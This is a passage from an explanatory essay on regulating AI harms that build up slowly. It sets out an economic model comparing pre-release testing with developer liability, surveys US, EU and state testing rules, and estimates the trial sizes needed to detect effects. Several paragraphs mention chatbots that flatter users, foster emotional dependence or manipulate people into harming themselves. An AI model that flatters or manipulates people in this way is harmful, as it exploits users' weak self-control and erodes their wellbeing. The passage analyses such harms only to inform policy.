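The developer can first try the algorithm on a small group. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that even a tiny test fully reveals the harm. They then compare several rules:

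| Rule | Novelty of the algorithm | Testing before full release | Release once the harm is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator controls testing and release | Too high | Right | Right |
| Compulsory test, no liability | Not the best level | Right | Too often |
| Liability up to the developer's revenue | Too high | Too seldom | Right |
| Compulsory test and liability up to revenue | Right | Right | Right |
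| Unlimited liability | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for compulsory tests apply where a test is worth the delay. It would be better to release an algorithm immediately if it differs little from existing ones.

Approval does not solve the whole problem because approved algorithms can still do some harm. The developer ignores most of that harm when deciding what to build, so it takes too many risks.

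Unlimited liability works because a developer that pays for all the harm it causes makes the same choices as society would. But a company that goes bankrupt can't pay for all of it. Suppose an untested algorithm would earn 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of doing 2,000 of damage. The expected damage is 200, twice the benefit. If the developer can never owe more than its revenue, it expects to pay only 10, so it will release the algorithm without a test. A compulsory test prevents this, because a developer that knows the damage will be 2,000 would have to hand over everything it earned and so has no reason to release the algorithm.

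Combining testing with liability is attractive, but it depends on two assumptions that often fail for diffuse effects. The first is that a small test reveals the harm. In this economic model, the harm per person grows with the square of the number of users, so when 1 per cent of people use the algorithm, each person suffers only a ten-thousandth of the loss at full use. Non-users suffer just as much as users, so comparing the two groups would show no difference.

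The second assumption is that somebody can work out how much harm the developer caused. In the earlier example of a chatbot that slightly raised the rate of depression, the chatbot would have caused only one in 51 cases of depression among its users. Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The probability would be about 2 per cent for any one depressed user, so each would probably lose a lawsuit, however many extra cases the chatbot had caused in total.

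A regulator could avoid this by charging the company for the estimated total harm, without identifying the victims. That would be closer to the payment in the economic model, which Guerreiro and colleagues also describe as a tax. But the regulator would need a good estimate of the total, and several products may have contributed to it. The same difficulty limits Gans's finding, in another paper, that liability after the fact does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

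Guerreiro and colleagues also consider harms that people do to themselves because a product manipulates them or exploits weak self-control. A developer that doesn't share in those harms has even less reason to hold back. Flattery and emotional dependence resemble these harms more than they resemble pollution. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that regulators should require tests for both kinds of harm, and acknowledge that working out how to measure them will be difficult.

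### What current rules leave time for

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies reportedly wanted as few as 14, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

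The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Their makers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. But Europe may be loosening its approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported in September 2026 that Brussels had agreed to cut back rules much like those OpenAI was requesting.

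California requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a leading model, and New York will do so from the start of 2027. These reports concern catastrophes, so they would reveal little about slow effects on users. The European duty to report serious incidents is subject to the limits of incident reporting described earlier.

Suppose a chatbot's effect on some outcome grows steadily and reaches 0.3 standard deviations after a year. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial that filled each window would need the following numbers:

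| Length of trial | Rule or proposal with a similar period | Effect by the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary wait | 0.012 | 119,000 |
| 30 days | US framework, at most | 0.025 | 26,000 |
| 90 days | Draft US order | 0.074 | 2,900 |
| 1 year | None of these | 0.3 | 174 |

These figures are optimistic, since researchers also need time to recruit people and analyse the results. If the effect does not begin until the sixth month, none of the first three trials could detect it at any size.

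In a month, testers with suitable conversations could measure whether a new model flatters people slightly more than the old one. If they had volunteers ready, they could also repeat something like Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial and look for early signs of attachment. A month would be too short to find out whether attachment leads people to neglect their friends, or whether pupils lose skills over a school year.

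A longer testing period before release would reveal little about effects that arise between people, such as employers' loss of trust in cover letters, unless the test included a whole market.

Governments and companies could get more from a short window by using it to begin a study. In 30 days, a company could record how several thousand volunteers are doing, register its predictions for them, and randomly choose which regions will get the new model first. The study would continue after release, with the later regions as a comparison. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which results would stop further release, and the company would have to accept making some customers wait.
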